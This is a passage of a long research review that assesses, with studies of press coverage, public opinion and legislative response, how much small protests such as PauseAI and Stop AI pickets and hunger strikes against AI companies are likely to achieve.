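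### The Washington police records

Researchers can't detect selection bias from newspapers alone, because newspapers don't show which protests they left out. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of protest*, therefore started from police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991, the same two years that Biggs used for his figures on crowd size. They then looked for each demonstration in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the news programmes of three national television networks.

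Of 3,065 demonstrations over two years, the local newspaper reported 6.9 percent, the national newspaper 3.0 percent and national television 2.1 percent, or about 64, according to Wouters's *From the Street to the Screen*, which compares several studies of this kind. A German-language article on the same data, *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, adds that violence, or the prospect of it, improved a demonstration's chances of being reported.

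The two strongest predictors of coverage were the size of the crowd and whether the press was already interested in the issue. Interest in an issue tends to rise, last a while and fall, a pattern researchers call an issue attention cycle, and reporters are much more likely to cover a protest while interest is high. *News as Data, News as Action* (Oliver 2014), a set of lecture slides, lists the issues whose protests were most likely to be covered. In 1982 they were the war in Lebanon, nuclear weapons and the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee for women. In 1991 they were the Gulf War, health care and the economy, while protests about the environment were less likely than average to be covered.

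The share of demonstrations that got coverage also fell steeply between the two years, even among the largest. Television coverage seems to have become more dependent on the attention cycle over the same period. So the same 25 people with the same signs could get into the paper one year and be ignored another.

### How much crowd size matters

Small protests have a better chance of coverage in local newspapers, which have fewer events to choose from. Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, took 382 public events from the 1994 police records of Madison, Wisconsin, and searched the city's two newspapers for reports of them. The two papers together reported 32 percent of the events. Only 13 percent of the events took a standard protest form, and the rest included parades, concerts and races.

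| People at the event | Number of events | Share that a newspaper reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 19 | 5% |
| 6–15 | 35 | 9% |
| 16–30 | 62 | 29% |
| 31–99 | 86 | 28% |
| 100–499 | 86 | 28% |
| 500 or more | 55 | 75% |

Coverage jumped at around 15 people and again at around 500, and hardly changed in between. If pickets follow the same pattern, drawing 20 people instead of ten makes a report in the local paper about three times as likely, while growing from 30 to 300 makes little difference. The exact thresholds are unreliable, because the police records gave no indication of the size of 59 percent of the events and the researchers often had to estimate it. The disadvantage of having 15 people or fewer also became statistically uncertain in most versions of the analysis that allowed for other differences between events.

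After size, conflict mattered most to whether an event got coverage. The papers reported 52 percent of the events that involved a social or political dispute and 28 percent of the others. Neither disorder nor the lack of a permit made a difference once Oliver and Myers controlled for other factors. Reporters were also more likely to cover events close to where they already worked. When protesters blockaded the state's legislative chambers over an anti-abortion bill, the first reporters to arrive were already in the building on other business.

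Getting onto television is much harder. Wouters compared police records of 4,582 protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2010 with the main evening news on Belgium's biggest public and commercial stations. Only 11 percent appeared on either programme. Other things being equal, a protest of fewer than 26 people had a 4.3 percent chance of being covered, compared with 51 percent for one of more than 5,000. These sizes are mostly police forecasts, because the files often lacked a final count, but Wouters points out that journalists also have only the forecast when they decide whether to send a crew.

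Small protests could improve their chance of coverage by staging something symbolic. Wouters counted a protest as symbolic if it acted out its claim, as when Amnesty International members put on orange overalls and imitated torture to call for the closure of Guantánamo. Symbolic protests had a 17 percent chance of coverage, 12 percentage points more than other protests, and the advantage was greatest for small crowds. Applied to a picket of fewer than 26 people, his estimate gives a chance of roughly 13 percent, compared with about 4 percent otherwise. Disruption, such as blocking traffic or getting arrested, raised the chance for protests in general to 21 percent.

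Disruptive protests also got more airtime and were more likely to be headline items, while symbolic protests got neither advantage. Wouters suspects that journalists feel tricked by events so obviously made for the camera, and compensate by keeping the item short or placing it later in the programme.

Researchers disagree about how far protesters should adapt to reporters. Wouters cites a study in which environmental groups that sent out press releases and kept in touch with reporters got more coverage. He also cites a researcher who concluded the opposite after interviewing journalists and activists at American presidential conventions. Journalists there wanted protesters to be amateurs with a personal stake in the issue, and lost interest in people who sounded professional.

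The best day for press coverage also varies by place. In Washington, weekend protests got less coverage, probably because fewer reporters were working. Brussels television covered more of them, because little else was happening. PauseAI's habit of protesting on Saturdays could therefore increase coverage by one outlet and reduce it by another.

#### Protests missing from the police files

Police records miss protests too. The Madison researchers collected every public event they could find in newspapers and police files for May 1994. Oliver reports that 63 percent were only in the newspapers, 15 percent only in the police files and 22 percent in both. Many of the events were indoors or on private property, where police have little reason to keep a record. In Brussels, 82 protests that appeared on television were missing from the police archive.

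The true chance of coverage is therefore somewhat higher than these studies suggest. The gap is probably modest for outdoor protests in Brussels, where every protest officially needs permission. Adding the 82 missing protests would raise the share on television only from 11 percent to about 12. But nobody knows how many protests both the police and the press missed, and small, brief protests would be the easiest to overlook.

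### Reports about the event or about the argument

News coverage helps a cause only if readers learn what the cause is. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) examined how the press described the Washington demonstrations it covered. It used the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's distinction between episodic reports, which stick to a particular event, such as a march and its arrests, and thematic reports, which discuss the general problem behind it. Of 635 reports on demonstrations, 34 percent were mainly episodic, 24 percent were mainly thematic and 41 percent were a mixture.

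*Reporting demonstrations* (Wouters, 2015) describes the protest paradigm, a theory taken from McLeod and Hertog and also associated with Chan and Lee. The theory is that journalists routinely describe what protesters looked like and whether there was trouble, but leave out what they were protesting about. Without that, a protest can look senseless, and coverage may do the group more harm than good.

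The Washington reports fit the theory in one important respect. When there were counter-demonstrators, arrests or violence, reporters wrote more about the event and less about the issue, and were more likely to favour the authorities. This was clearest for protests involving the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation, where reports tended to focus on the fighting.

The theory did poorly in other respects. Two-thirds of the reports gave at least some attention to the issue. Smith and colleagues had expected most coverage to favour the authorities, but only 27 percent of the stories leaned either way, and most of those favoured the demonstrators. Television coverage was more thematic than newspaper coverage. The researchers attribute this to television mostly picking protests on subjects it was already covering, such as the Gulf War, and using them to discuss those subjects.

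Those results are from 1982 and 1991, and they cover only protests that newspapers reported. An editor who thinks a protest is silly can mock it or ignore it, and only mockery would show up in the data. The coverage may therefore make the press look friendlier to protesters than it is.

### Three AI protests in the news

Three protests in 2026 show how different kinds of AI protest have fared. Two were small, a one-person fast and a picket of two dozen people, and the third was a march of about 300.

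At least two technology outlets, TechSpot and Tom's Hardware, had reported Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic by its third day, and Gizmodo also covered it. TechSpot set out his eight conditions for ending the strike. Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment and got no immediate answer. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware both wrote neutral headlines about the strike entering its third day, while Gizmodo named the cause in its headline, "A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI".

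A list of conditions isn't quite an argument, though. Someone could read that Callender wants Anthropic to stop all AI research without learning why an intelligent person would think that necessary. Tom's Hardware also quoted him on why a long fast would be bad press for the company. That's fair to quote, but readers learn about his tactics from it and nothing about the danger of AI.

Two dozen people picketed outside OpenAI in October, a poor turnout for a national walkout, but KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported it and put the demand, "Freeze AI Now", in its headline. A crowd of that size would rarely have made the television news in Brussels. KQED may have been interested because the picket was part of a walkout in 50 places, and because OpenAI is a local company that people were already talking about. In Madison, too, the papers covered eight of ten events by local branches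 of national movement organisations, compared with two of six by purely local ones. Those numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a small picket is more likely to be covered if it is part of something bigger.

The London march of February 2026 got the most varied coverage. Transformer ran the headline "Scream if you want to move slower!" and described the crowd's many different worries, which was accurate but made the demand for a pause one complaint among several. The Islington Tribune reported in its headline that protesters had urged technology companies "to put the brakes on AI", which is close to what PauseAI wanted, and printed a reply from DeepMind. Anews and Yeni Şafak were still echoing PauseAI's press release nine months later, so the release seems to have been an efficient way to get coverage.

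The headlines of these reports, at least, don't fit the protest paradigm well. But all three protests were orderly, and the Washington evidence suggests that the paradigm describes coverage best when there is trouble. The protests at Anthropic on 19 November are a harder test of whether headlines depart from the paradigm, because police arrested four people there. KTVU's headline said that protests had met the company's Wall Street debut, and International Business Times UK's mentioned the "terrifying" prospect of AI. Neither headline mentioned the arrests.

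Both headlines led with the share sale. This fits the attention cycle, since the sale was one of the week's biggest business stories and would have been in the news without any protest. AI has been so prominent in 2026 that protests about it probably have an unusually good chance of coverage for their size, much as anti-war protests did in 1991. If press interest fades, the same pickets may get much less coverage, and organisers could easily blame themselves for the drop.

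### Whether coverage is an achievement in itself

Michaël Trazzi thought press coverage was one of the two main things his hunger strike outside DeepMind had achieved. Many organisers would say the same of their own protests. Coverage is the easiest outcome to point to, and it can bring an argument to people who would never walk past the building. One attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed PauseAI's San Francisco protest in October 2023. Television can reach far more. The two Belgian news programmes together drew about three-quarters of the audience at that hour.

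But television coverage takes a lot of protesting. At the Brussels rate, pickets of fewer than 26 people would need about 23 attempts for each appearance on the evening news. With 25 people standing outside for three hours each time, that is more than 1,700 volunteer hours for an item that lasts a minute or two. If a third of reports barely mention the issue, as in Washington, getting one that does would take about 35 pickets, or 2,600 hours. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two cities and two decades, and online outlets have more room than a half-hour news programme. Adding some theatre would cut the hours by more than half. Still, an afternoon spent talking to a reporter who already covers AI might achieve as much.

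A local weekly or a specialist newsletter reaches far fewer people than the evening news. Many of the newsletter's readers have presumably already heard the case for a pause, so they mostly learn about the movement from the report. A local paper's readers are less likely to know the argument, so a short item there might do more good per reader, even if it looks less impressive on a group's website.

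It is also hard to say how much a report of a protest adds to what people would have read about the issue anyway. Oliver and her colleagues made a preliminary check in Madison, using some 40 protests on four issues: abortion, the death penalty, funding for disability services and a mine near Crandon in northern Wisconsin. They counted the articles about each issue in the 15 days before and the 15 days after each protest. On average, the papers published about the same number afterwards, or slightly fewer. Only the mine seemed to get more attention after protests than before.

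The protests may still have attracted attention. Campaigners often protest days before a vote or court decision, and coverage naturally drops afterwards. It might have dropped further without the protests. Coverage would follow the same pattern around an AI summit, so a group that protested on the eve of one would be wrong to credit itself with every article that week. But the check is evidence against the idea that a protest usually makes the press take up an issue.

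Large protests may do better. *Street Demonstrations and the Media Agenda* examines coverage of 48 large demonstrations in nine countries and finds that violence briefly raises media attention to the issue, while size sustains it for longer. A picket is too small to sustain coverage that way, and violence would be wrong and, if the Washington reports are any guide, would do more harm than good. Persistence might make up for size, since a fast gives reporters a new day count to report, as the headlines about Callender's third day showed. But Pho's report on the tenth day also covered other AI protests, and a story loses interest when only the day count changes.

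A small protest is most likely to be reported when AI is already in the news, which is also when coverage of it adds least. Protesters who appeared in coverage of Anthropic's share sale reached business readers, some of whom may not have known that anyone considered the company's work dangerous. But Anthropic had already warned investors about unsupervised AI design in its prospectus, so reporters could have raised the subject without the protesters. Coverage of an unexpected picket in a quiet week would add more, but reporters would probably ignore it.

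Counting press coverage can also change how a group behaves. Oliver points out that coverage rewards protesters, who then tend to repeat whatever got it. A group that judges its pickets by the number of press cuttings will learn that theatre gets more coverage than standing quietly with signs, and that arrests get more still. It won't learn from the cuttings whether any reader understood why it wants a pause.

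## What the public makes of a protest

Psychologists can ask people directly what they think of protesters, which press cuttings can't show. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one of several versions of a news report about a protest, then ask how much the participant supports the protesters or would be willing to help them.

### How big the effects are

Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, with 4,598 participants altogether. On average, outsiders' support for a movement was 0.25 standard deviations higher when its tactics were nonviolent. If people rate a movement from 0 to 10 and about two-thirds of them answer within 2.5 points of the average, that is a difference of about 0.6 points.

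This is the gap between people who read about a nonviolent movement and people who read about a violent one. It doesn't show what a peaceful picket achieves, because the alternative to one is normally no picket. Some of the studies also had a control or baseline group, and compared with those groups, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations. If nonviolence had no effect, chance would produce a result like this about 9 percent of the time, so even this modest figure is uncertain.

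The last column of the table shows how often a person picked at random from the first group would be more supportive than one picked from the second, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the reports made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | First person more supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent with violent, all studies | 0.25 | 57% |
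| Nonviolent with violent, published studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Nonviolent with violent, unpublished studies | 0.22 | 56% |
| Nonviolent with control group | 0.17 | 55% |
| Violent with control group | −0.03 | 49% |

Orazani and colleagues took the gap between published and unpublished studies as a sign that journals prefer strong results. The gap disappeared when they controlled for features of the protests, such as whether the target was the government, so it may have another cause. But their unpublished studies included dissertations and conference presentations, which had at least been written up. Studies that researchers abandoned halfway are probably missing, and those are the most likely to have found no effect.

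There are other reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. People in an experiment read or watch the whole report because they are asked to, whereas most people never come across news of a picket, and many who do will see only the headline. Experiments also tend to ask for opinions straight afterwards, before anyone has had time to forget the protest or hear the other side. Telling a researcher that you would help a movement is also easier than helping it.

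Suppose a local paper reports a picket in a city of a million people, and 10,000 of them read the story. If half of those readers were already sympathetic and the full effect of 0.17 applied, about 57 percent would be sympathetic afterwards. That is 700 more people, or 0.07 percent of the city, too few for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. It would still be a remarkably large effect for 90 volunteer hours, which is a good reason to suspect that the real effect is much smaller.

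Research on real protests has its own biases. Ruud Wouters lists three in a research proposal, *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences* (2025). Most studies look at a single event or movement, which researchers often choose because it seemed to have an effect. They also usually compare opinion before and after without checking who had heard of the protest. Choosing cases that seemed to work probably makes protest look more persuasive than it is, and small pickets rarely seem effective enough to be chosen.

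### Which protesters win people over

Wouters also ran two experiments on what makes protesters persuasive, published as *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019). He showed people edited television reports, one set about a demonstration by asylum seekers in Belgium and the other about a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality in the United States. The Belgian viewers were a representative sample of citizens, according to his conference summary, *Getting Public Opinion on their Side*. He tested the four qualities that Tilly says protesters display (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment) and added a fifth, diversity.

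In both countries, viewers were more supportive when the protesters were diverse, behaved well and acted together. The experiments also varied the number of protesters and their commitment, but Wouters doesn't include these in the consistent pattern he reports, so their effects were probably weak or uneven. Viewers' existing opinions strongly influenced their reactions. In the American experiment, some of the effect came from viewers identifying more with the demonstrators.

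Politicians reacted differently. In the Belgian experiment described earlier, Wouters and Walgrave found that numbers and unity mattered most consistently to them, while the presence of Belgian sympathisers beside the asylum seekers made no significant difference. Perhaps this is because politicians want to know how many voters care, while ordinary viewers want to know what sort of people are protesting. If so, a small group has a better chance with the public than with politicians, because it can behave well and agree on a message however small it is. But size might still matter when there are only 12 people in the picture, even if it makes little difference between two crowds of respectable size.

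It has been hard to make AI protests both diverse and united. The San Francisco protest of October 2023 had a clear demand, but most of the protesters came from one circle of acquaintances. The London march of February 2026 was more diverse but less united. Thirty people from different walks of life with one demand would probably make a better impression than either, though they are harder to recruit.

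One speaker at the November 2026 rally at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over the AI industry's approach to safety, International Business Times UK reports. Viewers who wonder whether protesters know what they are talking about may find him more convincing than placards. But few viewers are likely to identify with an AI researcher, which may offset the credibility he adds.

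### How a protest can set its cause back

If people support protesters they identify with, they may turn against a cause whose supporters seem strange to them. Pho's report on Elliot Callender's hunger strike includes a photograph of him on the eighth day, holding a sign that tells Anthropic to stop "doing really stupid idea". The phrase is presumably a play on RSI, or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's employees will get the joke, but most people walking past won't, and some may just think the sign is badly worded.

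Tactics can also reduce support for a movement. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions, meaning those people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Whether an extreme protest does worse than no protest is a separate question. In Orazani and colleagues' analysis, even violence left people about as willing to help as the control group. But the 1968 riots apparently lost the Democrats votes, so the laboratory result is weak evidence that violence is harmless to a movement.

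People seem to object to violence mainly on principle. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries that found much more support for nonviolent tactics than for violent ones. Participants preferred nonviolence chiefly because they thought it morally right, and less because they expected it to work. A group that defends its disruptive tactics by explaining why they are effective may therefore not address the public's main objection.

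Blocking a road is harder to classify than a riot. Orazani and colleagues counted it as nonviolent, along with peacefully occupying a government building, because the protesters don't intend to harm opponents or their property. Feinberg and colleagues counted it as extreme. A group that reads only the research on nonviolence could therefore conclude that the public will like a blockade, although the experiments on disruption suggest the opposite.

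Disruptive protests can still win broad public support, as Dutch farmers did when they burned hay bales and blocked highways to protest against limits on nitrogen pollution. Wouters, who recounts the case, thinks it helped that they turned an argument about the environment into one about arbitrary government. Farmers may also have been popular already. And people remember the farmers because they succeeded, so the example has the same weakness he criticizes in other research.

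People can also dislike protesters without rejecting what they want. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, surveyed the British public at three points around a series of disruptive climate protests, with fresh respondents each time. Only 18 percent supported the protests, but support for climate policies didn't fall significantly. A critic pointed out that the protests may have made people feel they ought to sound concerned about the climate, which could hide a backlash. Social Change Lab replied that such unpopular protests were unlikely to create that pressure. The critic's worry still seems reasonable, because people can dislike the protesters and still feel awkward telling a pollster that they don't care about the climate.

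Academics who study movements are more favourable to disruption than the experiments would suggest. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 of them what makes a movement succeed, and they ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor. Sixty-nine percent thought disruptive tactics were effective on issues that already have high public awareness and support. They may be right even if disruption annoys people, because a movement can win through pressure and attention without being liked.

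Stop AI's sit-down at Anthropic in November was mildly disruptive. It mainly inconvenienced people trying to enter the building, whereas a blocked highway holds up thousands of drivers who have nothing to do with the dispute. That should make public sympathy easier to keep. Few people are likely to have been put off anyway, since at least two reports that day left the arrests out of their headlines.

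AI protest could do a slower kind of harm if it became identified with one political side. Wouters expects protest to be especially good at strengthening people's sense of who is on their side and who isn't. Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable both have founders from the climate movement. These founders bring experience and members, but a conservative voter who is worried about AI may decide that the protesters aren't on her side.

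### When a radical group helps a moderate one

A movement's radical flank is the part that is more radical in its tactics, its demands or its unwillingness to compromise. Its protests may make moderate groups look more reasonable by comparison. Researchers writing for Waging Nonviolence say their work suggests that shocking tactics, such as throwing soup at paintings, can raise support for moderate groups with the same cause. In the best-known example, from Britain, Ostarek and co-authors found that Just Stop Oil, a climate group known for disruptive protests, increased support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

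Stop AI and PauseAI look like a similar pair. Stop AI wants a permanent halt and blocks doorways, while PauseAI mostly stands outside with signs. If the effect carried over, the arrests at Anthropic would make a pause sound like the sensible middle position.

But that can only happen if people can tell the groups apart. Few people would confuse Just Stop Oil with Friends of the Earth, which had been famous for decades. PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are all new, and a newspaper reader could easily take them for one organisation. PauseAI would then share the blame for the blockade and benefit little from the contrast. The press count for 19 November combined the two rallies.

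Most people may see PauseAI itself as the radical group, because halting frontier AI development is a bigger demand than a politician's call for independent safety audits. Its pickets might so make it easier to pass a law requiring audits. Some members would welcome that, while others would see it as a way for governments to avoid a pause.

These are guesses, because the experiments described above all predate 2023, when the AI protests began, and the research on radical groups is about climate activism. The guesses would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could show some people a report of a PauseAI picket, others a report of a Stop AI blockade and the rest an unrelated story, then ask all of them whether they support a pause.

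### Whether protest makes the worry look eccentric

AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing catastrophes, has never been entirely comfortable with street protest. Pho describes a gap between how urgent its advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. They are reluctant partly because they fear looking eccentric. The idea that AI could kill everyone already sounds like science fiction to many people, and the main remedy has been to have respectable people say it, as Hassabis and others did in their 2023 statement. Advocates worry that a few protesters with home-made signs could undo some of that work.

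Speakers can unintentionally add to the impression. At Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo compared autonomous AI development to something "a comic book supervillain mad scientist" would pursue. Supporters probably enjoyed the vivid comparison, but a sceptic could take it as proof that the whole worry comes from comic books.

Defenders of protest reply that polls already show wide public concern about AI, so protesters are only saying aloud what many people think. Wouters's experiments give this some support, because people's existing views strongly affected how they judged protesters. If most viewers are already worried, most should start out sympathetic.

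But people can worry about AI without wanting to halt its development. Someone who fears for her job, or dislikes what chatbots are doing to her children's homework, may tell a pollster she is "very concerned" and still think a ban on more powerful systems is absurd. The reply is therefore stronger for a protest with a broad complaint than for one demanding a pause to prevent extinction. A poll question about a pause would be much better evidence than one about concern.

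If the reply is right, it also limits what a picket can achieve, since fewer people are left to convince. Wouters expects protest to make an issue seem more important, and to appeal to people who already agree, more often than it changes anyone's position. That could still be useful. Somebody who tells a pollster she is worried about AI may not think about it again for months, and seeing thirty people outside an office might remind her.

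Protesters probably had more reason to fear looking eccentric in 2023 than they do now. They can quote Anthropic's own warning to its investors, which makes them harder to dismiss as cranks. A long fast or a joke that only insiders understand is more likely to make them look strange than the warning is.

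## Whether protest changes what legislators say and how they vote

PauseAI and its allies want laws, or treaties that legislatures would have to ratify, so they will eventually need legislators' support. Researchers have looked for the influence of protest on legislators' attention, their positions and the enactment of laws. Attention is the time legislators give a subject in hearings, questions or speeches. Position is the side they take, which is easiest to see in roll-call votes, which record each member's choice.

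Protest is more likely to draw legislators' attention to an issue than to get a law passed, because raising an issue takes little effort and carries little risk. An MP can ask a minister about AI in half a minute without committing herself to anything or annoying her party. A vote stays on her record, and in Britain her party normally tells her how to cast it. A law needs a majority, parliamentary time and usually the government's support, so hundreds of people who never saw the protest have to agree to it.

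American research mostly fits this pattern. *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart, 2012) summarises eleven American studies, several of them about the environment. In one, a larger environmental movement led to more hearings in Congress but not to more laws. In another, protest had no direct effect on legislation. A third found that protest helped produce environmental laws alongside more conventional lobbying.

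Legislators' attention can also hurt the protesters' cause. A committee that holds a hearing on AI may invite mostly company executives, and Walgrave and Vliegenthart warn that legislators who take up a movement's issue sometimes decide the opposite of what the movement wanted.

### Hearings in Congress

Brayden King, Keith Bentele and Sarah Soule (2007) studied congressional hearings between 1960 and 1986 on rights issues such as abortion and the rights of older and disabled people (13 issues, according to Baumgartner and McCarthy's study guide to their work, *Protest, Social Movements and Public Policy*). They reasoned that lawmakers have limited time, so an issue gets a hearing when frequent protests make it stand out from the others. They therefore measured how often people protested about each issue relative to the rest. Congress held more hearings on an issue when protests about it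 were more frequent by this measure, even after the researchers allowed for public opinion, press coverage, the strength of organised groups, and earlier laws and court cases.

But they compared protests and hearings in the same year, so it is hard to know which came first. If a committee announces a hearing on disability rights in March, disability groups have a good reason to protest in April. That seems to have happened with the American women's movement. Soule, McAdam and colleagues (1999) studied 1956 to 1979 in three-month periods and found little sign that women's collective action had affected either hearings or roll-call votes. Walgrave and Vliegenthart read their results as showing that hearings led to protests. The same doubt applies to AI protests held before a summit.

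How clearly protesters state their demands may matter as well as how often they protest. Fassiotto and Soule argue in *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of attention in Congress, that protests with a clear and focused message are more likely to influence policy than unfocused ones. This agrees with the Belgian experiment, in which politicians responded to unity among protesters. But a clear message from a picket of 30 people mostly helps a legislator understand what those people want, and she may still think that few others want it.

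### Marches in Belgium

Walgrave and Vliegenthart sorted 10,556 parliamentary questions, 5,088 cabinet decisions, 1,198 laws and 3,839 marches in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 into 25 subjects. They checked whether a subject got more attention in the week after a march or, for laws, in the following months, allowing for how much attention it was already getting. This makes reverse causation less of a worry than in the study of congressional hearings.

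The effects were small and differed between institutions:

- **Cabinet decisions.** Each additional march on a subject raised the number of cabinet decisions about it in the following week by 0.7 percent. An average subject got about two decisions every three weeks, so it would take more than 200 marches to produce one extra decision.
- **Laws.** The number of marches made no difference, but their size did. When marches on a subject were larger by an average of 1,000 people, parliament passed 0.9 percent more laws on it. This result only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance, which counted only effects in the expected direction.
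- **Parliamentary questions.** Marches in general had no clear effect. But on five subjects associated with newer movements (the environment, transport, defence, energy and overseas aid), one more march raised the number of questions by 12.6 percent. Members asked about one question a week on the environment, so that is one extra question for every eight marches.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart had expected marches by the newer movements to matter more. Trade unions and other established groups sit on the official bodies that advise Belgian ministers, and march when negotiation fails. Environmental and peace groups had fewer members and less access, so they relied mainly on protest to get noticed. PauseAI is in a similar position, so the figure for these movements is the most encouraging one for PauseAI. But the marches behind that figure were much larger than a picket, and the environmental ones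 averaged 541 people.

Belgium doesn't fit the American pattern neatly, because marches affected cabinet decisions and laws more consistently than they affected questions in parliament. Walgrave and Vliegenthart attribute this to the weakness of the Belgian parliament. Protesters there address the government directly, and the government initiates nearly all successful legislation. Their measure of legislation counts every law on a subject, regardless of who wanted it, so it shows less than it seems to. Applied to AI, it would count a law that made data centres easier to build the same as one that stopped companies from training larger models.

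Some of the influence passed through the news. Large marches got more coverage, and coverage led to more questions and cabinet decisions. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, a later study of six West European countries by Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, also found that media coverage of protest increased attention to the issue in parliamentary questions. Most pickets get no coverage, so they usually can't influence politicians this way.

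### Climate protest and British MPs

The closest research to the British AI protests concerns Fridays for Future, the school strikes that grew out of Greta Thunberg's sit-in outside the Swedish parliament. Barrie, Fleming and Rowan (2023), in *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?*, tested whether MPs mentioned the climate more often when there was a climate protest in their constituency. They searched about 2.4 million tweets and 150,000 House of Commons contributions by 553 MPs, made between the general elections of June 2017 and December 2019.

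A local protest led to 0.21 extra climate tweets from an MP on the day and almost none the day after, or about one extra tweet for every five protests. This is a large effect relative to the usual rate, since even in 2019 the average MP tweeted about the climate only about once every 16 days, but it is tiny in absolute terms. If a picket of 30 people for three hours had the same effect, one extra tweet from an MP would take about 450 volunteer hours.

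Speeches in the Commons did not increase. Most of the protests were on Fridays, when many MPs are in their constituencies, so Barrie and colleagues also counted speeches over the following week and on the next day parliament sat, but they still found no increase. In October 2019, two petitions, each with more than 100,000 signatures, prompted debates on deforestation and restoring nature, which gave MPs an easy opportunity to mention local protesters' concerns. MPs whose constituencies had seen recent and repeated protests were somewhat more likely to speak, but the difference could have arisen by chance.

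Barrie and colleagues chose climate protest partly because they thought an effect was most likely there. All the main parties already supported action on the climate, so an MP could agree with the strikers without defying her own party. An MP who endorsed a pause in AI development would be taking more of a risk. Labour MPs, then in opposition, reacted more than Conservatives. Eighteen Labour MPs and four Conservatives went to the protests, so MPs may have posted some of the extra tweets just to say where they had been.

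The study found no evidence that local protests gain influence as they accumulate. MPs who had already seen many in their constituencies didn't react more strongly to the next one. They didn't clearly react less either, so a monthly picket may not lose much of its effect through repetition.

Barrie and colleagues could detect only a protest's effect on the local MP compared with other MPs, so their method would miss it if the strikes as a whole persuaded every MP to talk more about the climate. That could well have happened. Commons contributions that mentioned the climate rose from 1.0 a day in 2017 and 2018 to 3.6 a day in 2019. In the week after Thunberg spoke at parliament, MPs endorsed a motion declaring a climate emergency, which Jeremy Corbyn introduced by citing an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism." Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) also report that the strikes increased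 the Green vote in the 2019 European elections, and they found weaker evidence that politicians gave the climate higher priority. But these are effects of an international wave of protest, and a picket that isn't part of one can expect only local effects.

### Votes on the Vietnam War and civil rights

In *The War at Home*, McAdam and Su (2002) compared protests against the Vietnam War with Congress's recorded votes on the war from 1965 to 1973. They distinguished the pace of voting (how many war-related votes Congress held) from its direction (how far the votes favoured peace).

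After large demonstrations, Congress voted on the Vietnam War more often, but the votes were less likely to favour peace. After protests with violence or property damage, Congress voted less often, but more in favour of peace. The number of votes depended more on the size of protests than on how often they happened. McAdam and Su called these results mixed. The results are hard to reconcile with Lohmann's theory that moderate crowds give leaders better information than extreme ones.

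Perhaps a big march pushes legislators to hold a vote before the protesters have a majority. Violence may also have broken out when the war was going badly, which would have turned legislators against the war anyway, though the analysis did account for events in the war. The result is a poor argument for violence because it depends on one unusual war, and other research finds that riots lose votes for their own side. But it does show that more attention doesn't amount to progress on a movement's demand.

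Daniel Gillion studied civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s. In *The Political Power of Protest*, he found that they had a small but detectable effect on legislators in Congress. Some protests carried more weight than others. Gillion's marks of a protest that politicians would take seriously were:

- It lasted longer than a day.
- It involved more than 100 people.
- Political organisations were attached to it.
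- Police were present.
- There were arrests, injuries or reports of property damage.
- Somebody died.

A small protest, by the definition used here, never earns the mark for size, but it can earn several of the others, since one person can stay for weeks and four people can get arrested. This gives some support to the idea that persistence and disruption make up for numbers. But the protesters in Gillion's research were often members of racial and ethnic minorities with widely recognised grievances, and their representatives could assume that many neighbours shared them. An MP has less reason to assume that many constituents share a protester's fear of superintelligence. LaGina Gause's finding that legislators respond more to people for whom protesting is harder also suggests that Gillion's results may not carry over to AI protests.

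Protest can also change how a legislature votes by changing who holds its seats. The Tea Party rallies seem to have slightly shifted how members voted and led some Democrats to stand down. Gillion and Soule found that where liberal protest increased, more experienced Democratic candidates came forward to challenge the incumbent in House elections, according to Stanford GSB's *How Protests Can Swing Elections*. They think possible challengers see local protest as a sign that the incumbent is vulnerable. A picket of thirty people is unlikely to make a legislator stand down, especially over an issue on which the main parties hardly differ.

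### Does protest add anything to public opinion?

Paul Burstein, an American sociologist, is the best-known sceptic of the idea that protest sways legislators. He argues that legislators want to win the next election, so on issues voters care about they do roughly what most voters want. Protesters are nearly always a small minority. A legislator would risk her seat by siding with them against the majority, and if the majority agreed with them, she would probably have voted that way anyway. On this view, protest matters only if it changes what voters think, how much they care, or what legislators know about them, so its effect should mostly disappear once researchers control for public opinion.

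Some evidence supports Burstein. Anne Costain and Steven Majstorovic (1994) found that the women's movement influenced the number of bills Congress passed on women's issues only through public opinion. But Burstein's early research with William Freudenberg (1978) found that antiwar demonstrations had a significant effect on Senate votes about Vietnam, even when the analysis included public opinion.

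Jon Agnone (2007) studied the American environmental movement and argued that protest amplifies public opinion. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds climate protest and so has an interest in the answer, quotes him as saying that high levels of both influence policymakers "in ways that would be impossible if each existed without the other." The fund takes this to mean that protest makes public opinion more salient, so legislators are more likely to act on it.

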